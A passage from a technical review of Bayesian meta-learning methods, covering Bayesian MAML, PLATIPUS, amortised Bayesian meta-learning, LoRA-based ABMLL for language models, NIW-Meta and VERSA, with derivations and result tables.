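In the reinforcement-learning tests, each particle was a policy, a network that controls a simulated robot. The robots, a two-dimensional cheetah and a four-legged ant, had to reach a target speed in some tasks and run forwards or backwards in others. Expected reward replaced the log posterior in the update, and the repulsion encouraged the policies to behave differently.

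One comparison used TRPO, an existing algorithm, for the outer update in both methods, so only the inner updates differed. The interacting particles did significantly and consistently better than independent ones, which is the clearest evidence in the paper that the interaction itself helps. A second comparison tested the chaser loss against Reptile, a simpler meta-learning method that also measures distances between weights. Bayesian MAML did better overall there too.

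The advantage was large in the direction tasks and small in the speed tasks. Kim and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a robot running in a given direction can always look for a faster gait, while one that has reached its target speed gains nothing by exploring further. As in the image experiments, more particles did not always help.

These results come from only three random seeds. The plots appear to use the reward of the best particle, which favours a varied group even if most of its particles do poorly. Each particle also gathers its own experience, so ten particles try a new task ten times as often as a single MAML model.

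### Stopping short of the posterior

One objection to Bayesian MAML is that five or ten particles cannot reach a neural network's posterior in a few steps. Liu and Wang assume many particles and many small steps in their argument for convergence, whereas Bayesian MAML takes a single inner step in most of its training.

Kim and colleagues reply that full coverage is neither achievable nor desirable. A large network with little data has a vast posterior, and most of it is useless for other tasks. They want to find a region useful for many tasks and start the particles there. With unlimited particles and steps, SVGD could capture the whole posterior, but the effect of the learned starting point would fade.

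The reply is consistent with how the method works, because the target contains only a generic prior centred on zero, and adapting for longer would gradually erase what meta-training had learned. But the reply also weakens the case for treating the particles' spread as posterior uncertainty. If the particles are meant to stop early, their spread depends on their starting positions and the number of steps, and only a calibration test can show whether it is right. Kim and colleagues judged their method mainly by accuracy, squared error and reward.

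### Tests by other groups

Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2019) later ran Bayesian MAML as a baseline for their own method in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference*, but could fit only eight particles in their GPU's memory. Their version of Bayesian MAML reached 49.17% ± 0.87 on 1-shot miniImageNet, within the error bars of MAML's published 48.70%. It was less well calibrated than their own method on both images and regression. They left the chaser loss out of the regression test and acknowledged that including it and using more particles might have improved the result.

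Snell and Zemel (2020), in *Bayesian Few-Shot Classification with One-vs-Each Pólya-Gamma Augmented Gaussian Processes*, tested both versions with 20 particles:

| 5-way accuracy | MAML | Bayesian MAML, query likelihood | Bayesian MAML, chaser loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species, 1-shot | 56.11% | 55.93% | 53.93% |
| Bird species, 5-shot | 74.84% | 72.87% | 71.16% |
| miniImageNet, 1-shot | 45.39% | 44.46% | 43.74% |
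| miniImageNet, 5-shot | 61.58% | 62.60% | 59.23% |

The chaser loss lowered accuracy in all four tests. The comparison with MAML is less controlled, because Snell and Zemel took the MAML figures from another paper. They also wrote their own classification code, since Kim and colleagues had released only the regression version, and adapted only the last layer because the method was slow. They note that adapting only the last layer may explain some of the drop.

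*PACOH* (2020) tests calibration with few training tasks, where protection against overfitting should matter most. In one experiment on handwritten characters, with 30 alphabets for training and 20 for testing, Bayesian MAML was more accurate than MAML (76.4% against 69.3%) but had a higher calibration error (0.191 against 0.109). A Bayesian network that also used SVGD, but with a plain Gaussian prior and no meta-learning, did better than Bayesian MAML on both measures, with 79.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.135.

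The pattern was similar in regression. Bayesian MAML had a higher average calibration error than the plain network on four of five problems, although by only 0.002 on one of them. *PACOH* attributes such failures to overfitting across tasks, which Bayesian MAML was meant to solve. The robustness that Kim and colleagues found with 100 sine-wave tasks did not extend to these problems.

### Later particle methods

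*PACOH* also uses SVGD, but each particle is a complete prior, with a mean and a variance for every weight. During meta-training, SVGD moves these priors towards ones that make the training tasks' data probable. A further prior over the priors discourages complicated ones when there are few tasks. The learned knowledge is thus part of the prior itself and does not depend on stopping early. On the handwritten characters, this method reached 88.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.091, the best in the comparison on both measures.

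*MARS* (2022) applies SVGD to functions instead of weights. Two networks with very different weights can compute the same function, for instance if they have the same hidden units in a different order. Repulsion between weights can therefore keep particles apart without making their predictions differ. *MARS* compares the particles' outputs at a set of inputs, and a network trained on earlier tasks supplies the gradient of the prior over functions. Because that gradient remains part of the target, longer adaptation does not erase the learned knowledge. But each new task takes 10,000 update steps with ten particles, so adaptation is no longer fast.

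A 2025 review, *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, lists Bayesian MAML among methods that suit low-dimensional problems and simple networks, and says their convergence is sensitive to the initial model. *Towards understanding Accelerated Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (Stein and Li, 2025) notes that SVGD can be slow in practice and adds momentum to the particles' movement. This version achieved a better log-likelihood in less time on Bayesian neural networks, though not in a meta-learning setting. Liu and Wang left the detailed theory of SVGD's convergence to future work, and *Finite-Particle Rates for Regularized Stein Variational Gradient Descent* (2026) derives convergence rates for a modified version with a finite number of particles.

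## Variational inference: PLATIPUS and amortised Bayesian meta-learning

Variational inference approximates the posterior with the closest member of a simple family of distributions, usually Gaussians. Gradient descent can find this member, and one can then sample any number of models from it, whereas Bayesian MAML has a small, fixed number of particles. The optimisation also sets the width of the Gaussian, while LLAMA derives the width from the curvature at a single point.

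### The variational lower bound

Take one task with data D, and let q(φ) be any distribution over its weights. The KL divergence from q to another distribution p is

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(φ) − log p(φ)]

where E_q is an average over weights drawn from q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

Bayes' rule, rearranged, gives log p(D | θ) = log p(D | φ) + log p(φ | θ) − log p(φ | D, θ) for every φ. Averaging over q, then adding and subtracting log q(φ), gives

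log p(D | θ) = E_q[log p(D | φ)] − KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ | θ)) + KL(q(φ) ‖ p(φ | D, θ))

The last term contains the unknown posterior, but the term is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound on the log-evidence, often called the ELBO. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the bound brings q closer to the posterior. Computing the bound requires only the likelihood and the prior.

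For a hierarchical model, one adds up the bounds of all tasks. If θ is uncertain too, with its own prior p(θ) and approximate posterior q(θ), the total is

Σⱼ { E[log p(Dⱼ | φⱼ)] − E_q(θ)[KL(qⱼ(φⱼ) ‖ p(φⱼ | θ))] } − KL(q(θ) ‖ p(θ))

The first term measures how well each task's weights explain its data. The second penalises moving those weights away from the shared prior, and the third penalises moving the shared prior away from what was plausible before seeing any task.

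In the five-observation example, let q be a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². The true posterior is also Gaussian, so the bound is highest when q matches it exactly, at m = 1 and s² = 1/6. If q had the right mean but the prior's variance of 1, the bound would be below the log-evidence by 1.60, the KL divergence from that q to the posterior.

A neural network's posterior is not in the variational family, so some gap remains. Most methods give each weight an independent Gaussian, which ignores correlations. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a Gaussian posterior, the best independent approximation gives each only 19% of its true variance. The KL divergence is large when q puts probability on weights that have almost no posterior probability, so a single Gaussian tends to fit only one peak when the posterior has two that are well separated.

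### Separate posteriors for each task

Amit and Meir (2017), in *Meta-Learning by Adjusting Priors Based on Extended PAC-Bayes Theory*, gave every training task its own Gaussian, with a mean and a variance for each weight. They trained these Gaussians and the shared prior together by gradient descent. Their main objective comes from a PAC-Bayes bound on the expected error on new tasks, but they also tried a variational objective.

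They tested the method on handwritten digits. Each task shuffled the labels in one experiment and swapped pixels in the other. On new tasks, the variational version had error rates of 0.85% with shuffled labels, after 5 training tasks, and 3.52% with swapped pixels, after 10. These were close to the results of the best PAC-Bayes versions. Learning from scratch gave 2.27% and 7.65% at best, and MAML gave 1.16% and 3.77%. However, each new task came with 2,000 training examples, so these were not few-shot problems.

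Storing a separate Gaussian for each task becomes impractical when there are many tasks. A four-layer image classifier with 32 filters per layer has about 33,000 weights, so each task's posterior takes about 65,000 numbers. A million tasks would need about 260 gigabytes to store them. The 64 training classes in miniImageNet form 7.6 million different sets of five, and each set gives many tasks because the images can also vary.

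Another problem besides storage, as Kim and Hospedales point out, is that when the learner draws a fresh task each time, it never returns to an old task to improve that task's posterior. One gradient step from a random start would leave that posterior almost useless.

Amortised inference avoids both difficulties. The learner trains one shared procedure that computes the posterior's parameters from a task's data, instead of storing a separate posterior for each task. It is called amortised because the effort of training the procedure is spread over all the tasks. PLATIPUS and amortised Bayesian meta-learning both build this procedure from gradient steps, but they model uncertainty in different parameters.

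### PLATIPUS: uncertainty in the starting weights

MAML starts every task from the same weights, whereas PLATIPUS draws the starting weights θ from a Gaussian and adapts each draw by ordinary gradient descent. Given a draw, the adapted weights φ are a single point, so the adapted models differ only because their starting weights differ.

Finn and colleagues first wrote a bound with approximate posteriors for both θ and φ. During meta-training, these posteriors could use the query labels. Those labels are missing on a new task, so the method would have needed a second set of inference networks. They therefore used Grant and colleagues' point approximation for φ and kept a distribution only over θ.

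The inference network for θ is not a separate network. It is a gradient step from the learned mean μ, followed by noise. For each training task, with support set S and query set Q, meta-training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw starting weights from q(θ | Q), a Gaussian with mean μ − γ_q ∇L(μ; Q) and variance v_q.
2. Adapt the draw on the support set: φ = θ − α ∇L(θ; S).
3. Compute p(θ | S), a Gaussian with mean μ − γ_p ∇L(μ; S) and variance σ².
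4. Update μ, σ², v_q, γ_q and γ_p to reduce L(φ; Q) + KL(q(θ | Q) ‖ p(θ | S)).

Each of the five learned quantities has one entry per weight, so PLATIPUS learns about five times as many numbers as MAML. To let gradients pass through the random draw, PLATIPUS uses the reparameterisation trick, which computes the draw as the mean plus the standard deviation times standard Gaussian noise. The noise does not depend on the learned quantities, so the draw is a differentiable function of them.

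Adapting to a new task requires no query labels. The learner draws θ from p(θ | S), takes the usual gradient steps on the support set, and repeats both steps for each additional model. In the simplest version, p(θ) is the same for every task. Finn and colleagues found that shifting its mean based on the support set often worked better, and argued that the shift compensates for the crude point approximation of φ.

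The KL term penalises differences between the distribution used in meta-training and the one available on a new task. The query gradient gives q(θ | Q) information about the correct answers. Without the penalty, the learner could rely on that information and then fail on a new task, where it is missing.

The penalty also explains how the spread arises. Suppose two training tasks have the same support set but different answers, and their query gradients lead to distributions over starting weights with means −1 and 1, each with variance 0.1. A single Gaussian has to fit both, and the one with the lowest average KL divergence has mean 0 and variance 1.1. On a new task with that support set, some draws will start near −1 and others near 1. If the loss has a minimum close to each, gradient descent can take them to different answers. A single Gaussian over starting weights can therefore produce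 adapted weights with several peaks.

### What the samples cover

Finn and colleagues first tested PLATIPUS on regression tasks in which half the functions were sine waves and half were straight lines. After adapting to five noisy points, PLATIPUS sampled only lines and waves. The samples moved closer together when it received more points, even though it had trained only on five-point tasks. On the circle tasks, MAML produced a single circle, while PLATIPUS produced many of different sizes and positions.

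The regression tasks also served as a test of active learning. Each model began with five points from a small region and could receive up to five more. PLATIPUS received the point on which its samples varied most, while MAML's points were chosen at random. PLATIPUS's error fell faster over the first one to three added points. The comparison does not include PLATIPUS with random points, so it does not show whether the advantage came from the choice of points or from PLATIPUS being a better learner.

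Finn and colleagues ran a numerical test on the face photographs, where three pairs of attributes explained the examples equally well. For each of 100 test tasks, they drew 15 models and assigned each model to the pair of attributes it fitted best. Coverage is the average number of pairs that received at least one model. As a control, they also tested a version of MAML with noise added to its gradient but no variational training.

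| Method | Accuracy | Coverage, out of 3 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 89.0% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| MAML plus noise | 84.3% | 1.89 | 0.68 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.05 | 88.3% | 1.59 | 0.67 |
| PLATIPUS, KL weight 0.15 | 87.8% | 1.94 | 0.56 |

With the larger KL weight, PLATIPUS covered almost twice as many explanations as MAML, and its accuracy was 1.2 points lower, a difference within the error bars. The control reached a coverage of 1.89 with noise alone, so this coverage is not difficult to achieve. Variational training mainly improved the samples, raising accuracy by 3.5 points over the control and clearly lowering NLL. With the smaller KL weight, PLATIPUS was still more accurate than the control, but it covered fewer pairs and its NLL was practically the same.

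A coverage of 1.94 is also well below the maximum of 3. If each of the 15 models had been equally likely to fit any of the three pairs, average coverage would have been 2.99. The samples usually missed at least one valid explanation, so the share of samples that fit an explanation is not a reliable estimate of its probability.

On 1-shot miniImageNet, which has little ambiguity of this kind, PLATIPUS reached 50.13% ± 1.86 accuracy, compared with 48.70% ± 1.84 for MAML. The error bars overlap, and Finn and colleagues did not present the benchmark as a test of uncertainty.

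### A variance that does not depend on the task

The main limitation of PLATIPUS is that it uses the same σ² for every task. The support set shifts the centre of the starting distribution but doesn't change its width. Finn and colleagues call this a "relatively impoverished estimator of posterior variance" and expect it to do worse when some tasks are much more ambiguous than others. They suggest making the variance depend on the support set.

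The spread of the adapted weights can still differ, because gradient steps shrink the noise more when the data constrain the weights more strongly. In the five-observation example, a step of size 1/6 turns a starting value θ into θ/6 + 1, so a starting variance of 6 becomes 1/6, which is the posterior variance. More points can therefore bring PLATIPUS's samples closer together even though σ² stays fixed.

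But the shrinkage does not follow Bayes' rule, so a width that suits one amount of data can be badly wrong for another. With one observation instead of five, the same step multiplies the starting value by 5/6, and the variance falls only from 6 to 4.17, whereas the correct posterior variance is 1/2.

The spread of the samples also depends partly on how the KL weight is tuned. Finn and colleagues used 1.5 for regression, 0.01 for the circles, and 0.05 or 0.15 for the faces, where a larger weight gave more varied samples. With a weight below 1, the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood.

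### Amortised Bayesian meta-learning

Ravi and Beatson (2019), in *Amortized Bayesian Meta-Learning*, put the uncertainty in each task's own weights. They kept the hierarchical model of Amit and Meir, but computed each task's posterior with a few gradient steps from a shared starting point instead of storing it. Meta-training learns a mean μ and a variance σ² for every weight. Together these form θ, which defines the prior N(μ, σ²) and is also the starting point for every task's posterior.

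For a new task, the learner sets the posterior's mean m to μ and its variance s² to σ². It then takes gradient steps on both to reduce

L(m, s²) = −E_q[log p(S | φ)] + KL(N(m, s²) ‖ N(μ, σ²))

where q is N(m, s²). At the start, the KL term is zero because the posterior and the prior are the same. As the steps fit the support set, the term grows and pulls the posterior back towards the prior. Each weight moves only as far as the data justify, and its variance can shrink by a different amount in every task.

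The procedure works well in the five-observation example. From a starting mean of 0 and variance of 1, five steps of size 0.1 give a mean of 0.990 and a variance of 0.162, compared with the exact values of 1 and 0.167. Ravi and Beatson used the same step size and number of steps when they meta-trained on images. With more steps, the approximation converges to the exact posterior, whereas MAML would approach the data's average of 1.2. Unlike in MAML and Bayesian MAML, longer adaptation therefore does not erase what meta-training learned.

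After the inner steps, meta-training evaluates the bound on the support and query sets together and changes θ to improve it. As in MAML, the gradient passes back through the inner steps, which involves second derivatives. The posterior depends only on the support set, because that is all the data a new task provides. Ravi and Beatson found that this worked better than using all the data, which could give a tighter bound.

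Amortised Bayesian meta-learning uses a point estimate for θ. Ravi and Beatson argue that when there are many more tasks than examples per task, there is little uncertainty about the shared prior, while a new task's weights remain uncertain. They also use θ as both the prior and the starting point for adaptation, which halved the number of parameters compared with learning the two separately, with no apparent loss of performance.

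The word "amortised" can be misleading here, and "semi-amortised" is more accurate. In a variational autoencoder, the best-known example of amortised inference, an encoder network outputs the parameters of the posterior in one pass. Ravi and Beatson's method has no encoder and amortises only the starting point, so it still optimises on every new task, taking ten gradient steps in their image experiments.

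### Reducing the noise in the gradients

The expected likelihood in L has no closed form for a neural network, so the learner estimates it from a few random draws of the weights, which makes the gradient noisy. In an ordinary Bayesian neural network this noise mainly slows training, but here it also affects adaptation, where a handful of noisy steps must produce the final posterior. Ravi and Beatson found it crucial to reduce the noise and used three techniques to do so.

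- In fully connected layers, they used the local reparameterisation trick. If the weights are independent Gaussians, a unit's total input is also Gaussian, with mean Σₖ aₖmₖ and variance Σₖ aₖ²sₖ² for inputs aₖ. The learner can draw this total separately for each example instead of drawing one set of weights for all of them. Errors from different examples then tend to cancel.
- In convolutional layers, they used Flipout, which draws one random change to the weights and flips its signs at random for each example. The changes are then nearly independent across examples.
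- They also put several copies of the support set into each batch, so that every image met several draws of the weights. With so few images, the copies still fitted into one pass on the GPU.

Both the local reparameterisation trick and Flipout need two matrix multiplications or convolutions per layer instead of one, which roughly doubles the number of operations in a forward pass.

### Learned variances by layer

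The learned prior shows which parts of the network change between tasks. A small σ² heavily penalises moving a weight away from μ, so all tasks effectively share that weight. In Ravi and Beatson's network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, many first-layer filters had standard deviations close to zero, and the deviations increased towards the later layers. This makes sense because early layers detect edges and textures that are useful for any class, while later layers must adapt to the new classes.

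Amit and Meir found the same pattern on tasks with shuffled labels, but the opposite on tasks with swapped pixels, where the output layer became nearly fixed and the earlier layers had more freedom to change. The variances therefore depended on how the tasks differed, not just on a layer's position. This is an advantage over the image version of Bayesian MAML, in which the designer decides in advance that only the last layer will adapt.

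On 1-shot miniImageNet, the method reached 45.0% accuracy, compared with 47.0% for MAML and 47.8% for PLATIPUS in Ravi and Beatson's own implementations. It was better calibrated than both, and it did better than MAML on bandit problems that required more exploration.

For the image experiments, Ravi and Beatson had to reduce the weight of the KL term in the inner steps, which can make the posterior much narrower. With a weight of 0.1 and the same prior, the posterior variance in the five-observation example would be 0.020 instead of 0.167. A wider learned prior could offset some of this narrowing.

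Amortised Bayesian meta-learning also uses a single Gaussian as the posterior for each task, whereas PLATIPUS can reach several solutions. PLATIPUS is therefore better suited to tasks with several distinct answers, and amortised Bayesian meta-learning to tasks that differ in how informative their data are. Ravi and Beatson did not run the face test, so there is no direct measurement of how many explanations their method would cover.

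### Low-rank adapters for language models

Storing a mean and a variance for every weight takes a lot of memory in a language model with billions of weights. Zhang, Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Meta-Learning at Scale for Large Language Models*, train fewer parameters by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8, the setting they used, training adjusts 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

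Their method, ABMLL, uses four such products for each adapted matrix. Two give the mean and log-variance of the shared prior, and two give those of the current task's posterior. The task's adapters start as copies of the shared ones, are trained for five gradient steps, and are replaced when the next task begins. Memory use therefore does not grow with the number of tasks.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B. In the main experiment, they trained on 34 text-classification tasks and tested on 15 others, all in multiple-choice form. Before testing on each new task, they adapted the models with five gradient steps on five small batches.

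| Method | Llama3-8B accuracy | Llama3-8B ECE | Qwen2-7B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 26.1% | 0.458 | 60.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 71.6% | 0.318 | 66.3% |
| LoRA, one task at a time | 74.5% | 0.288 | 69.6% |
| Reptile | 73.0% | 0.278 | 72.9% |
| ABMLL | 75.2% | 0.262 | 74.1% |

ABMLL was the most accurate on both models and the best calibrated on Llama3-8B. It used only 7.6% more peak memory than ordinary LoRA, because the frozen model takes up most of the memory in both.

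Training LoRA on one task at a time accounts for much of the improvement on Llama3-8B. That control, which uses the same sequence of tasks without the Bayesian model, came within 0.7 points of ABMLL. On Qwen2-7B the difference was 4.5 points. Reptile, which is not Bayesian, was about level with ABMLL on Llama3-8B when the test tasks were of a different type from the training tasks. An ECE of 0.262 is still high, because it means that confidence and accuracy differ by 26 percentage points on average.

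Adding examples to the prompt improved the methods' results. With Llama3-8B, ABMLL's accuracy rose to 77.4% and its ECE fell to 0.241, compared with 71.0% and 0.301 for a model trained only to learn from such examples. But ABMLL was less well calibrated on legal questions, where its ECE with Llama3-8B was 0.285, compared with 0.265 for the model without meta-learning of the weights.

ABMLL also lost less accuracy than Reptile or ordinary LoRA when the experimenters set 30% of the neurons in each layer's embedding to zero. On language-inference tasks, its accuracy fell from 82.2% to 79.0%, while Reptile's fell from 83.3% to 74.3% and LoRA's from 78.5% to 60.9%.

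It is harder to tell how much of this comes from Bayesian inference. The KL terms have a coefficient of only 10⁻⁸, but they still have an effect because they sum over a very large number of network weights. If a hundred million weights contributed 1 each, the scaled penalty would be 1. Reducing the coefficient to 10⁻¹⁶ lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 60.6%, and raising it to 1 lowered accuracy to 64.5%. The penalty clearly matters in meta-training, but with a coefficient of 10⁻⁸ the result is far from the posterior in Bayes' rule.

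On a new task, ABMLL drops the KL term, so the shared prior acts only as a starting point, as in MAML. It also uses a single draw from the posterior, so its prediction does not average over several models. The lower ECE may therefore come more from the solutions that meta-training tends to produce than from any uncertainty represented at test time.

Averaging is possible with adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) fits a distribution over adapters for a single task, without meta-learning, and averages several draws when calibrated confidence is needed. Training took 1.23 times as long as ordinary LoRA and used 1.003 times the peak memory. An ensemble used about three times the memory.

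### The objection from Kim and Hospedales

Kim and Hospedales argue that the Bayesian versions of MAML fall short of proper hierarchical inference. They object to the KL term in PLATIPUS. In the bound for the hierarchical model, the KL term compares each task's posterior over its own weights φ with the shared prior for those weights. PLATIPUS instead compares two distributions over the starting weights θ. In their view, this departs considerably from the original variational objective and amounts to aligning two adapted models, one of which was adapted using the query set.

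The departure is real, but PLATIPUS does have a valid bound for a different model. Suppose each task draws its own starting weights from p(θ | S), and gradient descent then turns them into φ. The weights φ are a fixed function of θ and S, so θ is the only random quantity and the only one that needs a KL term. The argument that gave the ELBO then gives

log p(Q | S) ≥ E_q[log p(Q | φ)] − KL(q(θ | Q) ‖ p(θ | S))

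This is the PLATIPUS objective with a KL weight of 1. Finn and colleagues say that θ becomes specific to the task once its distribution depends on the support set. The tasks in this model share learned quantities, such as μ and σ², but no random variable. The small KL weights are a more serious problem for the Bayesian interpretation, because with them the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a bound, even in this model.

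Kim and Hospedales also object that Bayesian MAML is not a hierarchical model, since it only replaces MAML's single adapted point with a set of particles and has no learned prior over weights to connect the tasks.

One reply is that a distribution over the shared prior matters little when there are many tasks, which is why Ravi and Beatson use a single point. Kim and Hospedales's own derivation leads to much the same result. They assume an unlimited number of tasks, which makes the optimal uncertainty about the prior's mean zero, and they use only the most probable prior on new tasks. But this reply does not justify Bayesian MAML's generic prior. Amortised Bayesian meta-learning, by contrast, learns a prior over each task's weights. Kim and Hospedales list it with the other methods but make no specific objection to it.

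### A closed-form update

Kim and Hospedales's alternative, NIW-Meta, is named after the normal-inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard choice for an unknown Gaussian mean and covariance. This is their approximate posterior for the shared prior. Its centre, m₀, is also the starting point for each task. Meta-training treats each task as follows:

1. Starting from m₀, take a few steps of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. Record the mean w and precision A of the weights along the way.
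2. Approximate the task's loss by a quadratic with minimum w and curvature A.
3. Combine this with the shared prior, which has precision P, to get the task's posterior: V = (A + P)⁻¹ and m = V(Aw + Pm₀).
4. Update the shared quantities by the gradient of the variational bound, treating w and A as constants.

The third step applies the rule that precisions add. In the five-observation example, A = 5, w = 1.2, P = 1 and m₀ = 0, which gives the exact variance of 1/6 and mean of 1. All the matrices are diagonal, so the formula takes little computation even in a large network.

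The main benefit is in the fourth step. MAML has to store every inner step so that the outer gradient can pass back through it. NIW-Meta passes gradients only through the formula, so it doesn't need to store the steps. On 1-shot miniImageNet with an 18-layer network, Kim and Hospedales found that NIW-Meta used less memory than MAML did with even one inner step, while MAML's memory use grew almost in proportion to the number of steps. With two or five Langevin steps, NIW-Meta took about as long to train per task as MAML did with one step.

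They also compared NIW-Meta with PLATIPUS on a mixture of lines and sine waves like the one Finn and colleagues had used. NIW-Meta had a squared error of 0.78 and a regression calibration error of 0.17, against 0.92 and 0.27 for PLATIPUS. PLATIPUS also did worse than one-step MAML, which had a squared error of 0.82, and it failed numerically with five inner steps. However, every method in this test fitted its last layer by a formula, unlike the original PLATIPUS. The test shows that NIW-Meta works well with that last layer, but it is weak evidence about PLATIPUS in its original form.

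The memory saving requires further approximations. The Langevin path starts at m₀, so w depends on m₀, and treating it as constant leaves out part of the gradient. First-order MAML makes a similar simplification, so comparing memory use with it would have been more informative than comparing with full MAML. The path is also very short. In the experiments with smaller networks, Kim and Hospedales took five steps and discarded the first two, so they estimated w and A from only three successive sets of weights. Langevin sampling approaches the posterior only after many small steps, so three neighbouring points may reflect the step size and the added noise more than the shape of the loss.

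The closed form makes meta-training less computationally demanding, but adapting to a new task still takes gradient steps. The learner starts from the most probable shared prior and optimises a mean and a variance for every weight, using a loss with a likelihood term and a KL term, much as Ravi and Beatson do.

*Scalable Bayesian Meta-Learning through Generalized Implicit Gradients* (2023) also avoids storing the optimisation path, by estimating the outer gradient with implicit differentiation. The gradient of the inner loss is zero at a minimum, and this condition determines how the minimum moves when the shared prior changes. The method therefore needs only the end point of the inner optimisation, but its result is exact only if that optimisation has converged.

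*LiFT* (Kim and Hospedales, 2025) later applied hierarchical Bayesian inference to fine-tuning large pretrained models. It combines Langevin steps with Gibbs sampling, which updates one group of variables at a time, and summarises the samples as a mixture of Gaussians, which can represent several peaks. But Zhang and colleagues note that the method's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of tasks, the same difficulty Amit and Meir had with separate posteriors.

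## Replacing adaptation with a single forward pass

All the methods so far take gradient steps on each new task to find a distribution over its weights. Advocates of amortised inference argue that the user of a few-shot classifier needs only the posterior predictive distribution, not a distribution over weights. The mapping from a support set to the posterior predictive is the same for every task in a family, so a network can learn it once, during meta-training, and then handle each new task with a single forward pass.

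*Meta-Learning Probabilistic Inference for Prediction* (Gordon, Bronskill and colleagues, 2018) introduces VERSA, a method intended for applications that need predictions for a very large number of small, related datasets. VERSA has no inner gradient steps, so meta-training needs no second derivatives, and it processed test tasks more than five times as fast as MAML.

### How VERSA learns to infer

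VERSA has an inference network with parameters λ, which takes a support set S and outputs a distribution q(φ | S) over the task's weights. Averaging over this distribution gives the prediction:

q(y | x, S) = ∫ p(y | x, φ, θ) q(φ | S) dφ

Gordon and colleagues measure the error of this prediction by its KL divergence from the true posterior predictive:

KL(p(y | x, S) ‖ q(y | x, S)) = E_p[log p(y | x, S)] − E_p[log q(y | x, S)]

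The network affects only the second term. Averaged over tasks, that term is the expected log-probability of a query label, and the training tasks supply such labels. The learner can therefore reduce the divergence without knowing the true posterior. In each round it draws a task, computes q(φ | S) from the support set, samples L settings of the weights and changes λ and θ to reduce

−log [ (1/L) Σₗ p(y | x, φₗ, θ) ]

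averaged over the query examples.

The variational bound usually scores the approximate posterior q on the same data used to compute it, so it needs a KL penalty to prevent overfitting. VERSA scores q on held-out data, where overfitting already raises the loss, so it has no KL penalty. It also has no explicit prior, because the inference network learns the prior implicitly.

VERSA also takes the logarithm of an average probability, as the simpler version of Bayesian MAML does, whereas the variational bound averages logarithms. If q puts equal probability on two settings of the weights, one giving the correct label a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.01, VERSA's objective is −0.79 and the bound is −2.36 before its penalty. Putting some probability on weights that predict badly therefore lowers the score much less in VERSA.

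Gordon and colleagues also fit MAML into this framework by treating its gradient step as inference that returns a single point. Their predictive objective explains why MAML tests its adapted weights on a separate query set. They note that this split does not follow from Grant and colleagues' account of MAML as empirical Bayes.

### Recovering a known posterior

Gordon and colleagues tested VERSA on a problem similar to the five-observation example. Each task has its own Gaussian mean, and the learner receives five or ten noisy observations of it. The inference network outputs a Gaussian whose mean is wΣy + b, a linear function of the sum of the observations, and whose log-variance is another linear function of that sum. After training on 250 tasks, the network produced posteriors for new tasks that closely matched the exact ones, even though the training loss depended only on its predictions.

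In the five-observation example, the exact solution is w = 1/6 and b = 0, with a constant log-variance of ln(1/6), or about −1.79. The test is easy because the network has only four parameters and can represent the exact answer. With ten observations, the correct w is 1/11. Gordon and colleagues ran the two sizes as separate experiments.

The method can recover the variance here because the noise level is known. The predictive variance must be 7/6 and the noise contributes 1, so q must contribute 1/6. In other models, a single prediction does not determine the width of the posterior. For a coin with an unknown chance of heads, the probability of heads on the next toss is just the posterior mean. A posterior concentrated at 0.6 and one spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.9 give the same prediction, so VERSA's loss cannot distinguish them. Gordon and colleagues therefore claim recovery of the true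 posterior only when the predictions identify it, though recovering the true predictive distribution does not require this condition.

### One inference per class

An inference network has to accept support sets of any size, with the examples in any order. VERSA does this by processing each example separately and then pooling the results with an operation such as averaging, whose output has the same length for one example or fifty.

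For images, all tasks share a feature extractor, and only the final linear layer is specific to the task. Predicting that layer's whole weight matrix at once would require a very large output and fix the number of classes in advance. VERSA instead runs the inference network once for each class c:

q(φ | S) = Π_c q(φ_c | support examples of class c)

Here φ_c is the weight vector and bias for that class.

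Computing each class's weights from its own examples alone is an approximation, because the best weights for recognising wolves depend on whether the other classes are huskies or teapots. Gordon and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for the approximation and found that full posteriors were close to ones that treat the classes separately. The approximation allows the number of classes to change after training. A network trained on tasks with 20 handwritten characters, with five examples of each, was still about 94% accurate when distinguishing 100.

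### Likelihood on image tasks

To compare the objectives fairly, Gordon and colleagues trained the same inference network with the variational bound. They also optimised a separate variational posterior for every task on the handwritten characters. The table lists the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on 5-way tasks.

| Method | Characters, 1-shot | Characters, 5-shot | miniImageNet, 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-shot |
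|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised variational inference | 0.179 | 0.137 | 1.328 | 1.165 |
| Variational inference for each task | 0.144 | 0.025 | – | – |
| VERSA | 0.010 | 0.007 | 1.183 | 0.859 |

VERSA's NLL of 1.183 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.31 for the correct label, compared with 0.27 for amortised variational inference and 0.20 for a classifier that ignores the image. Accuracy on 1-shot miniImageNet was 53.4% for VERSA and 44.1% for amortised variational inference.

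Gordon and colleagues attribute the difference to underfitting. With few examples, variational inference tends to stay too close to the prior, and an inference network makes this worse. The results on handwritten characters support both claims. Optimising each task separately reduced the 5-shot NLL from 0.137 to 0.025, and VERSA did better still despite using an inference network.

The table is weaker evidence about uncertainty. VERSA trains directly on held-out log-likelihood, which gives it an advantage on NLL. A nine-point gain in accuracy should also lower NLL, even if calibration is no better.

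### Conditional neural processes

VERSA still represents a task by a distribution over weights, whereas a neural process learns to predict a function's values directly from some of its points. Neural processes are modelled on the Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A Gaussian process has an exact formula for its predictions, but computing them for n support points and m query points takes time proportional to (n + m)³.

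Garnelo, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2018), in *Conditional Neural Processes*, replaced the formula with two networks, an encoder h and a decoder g:

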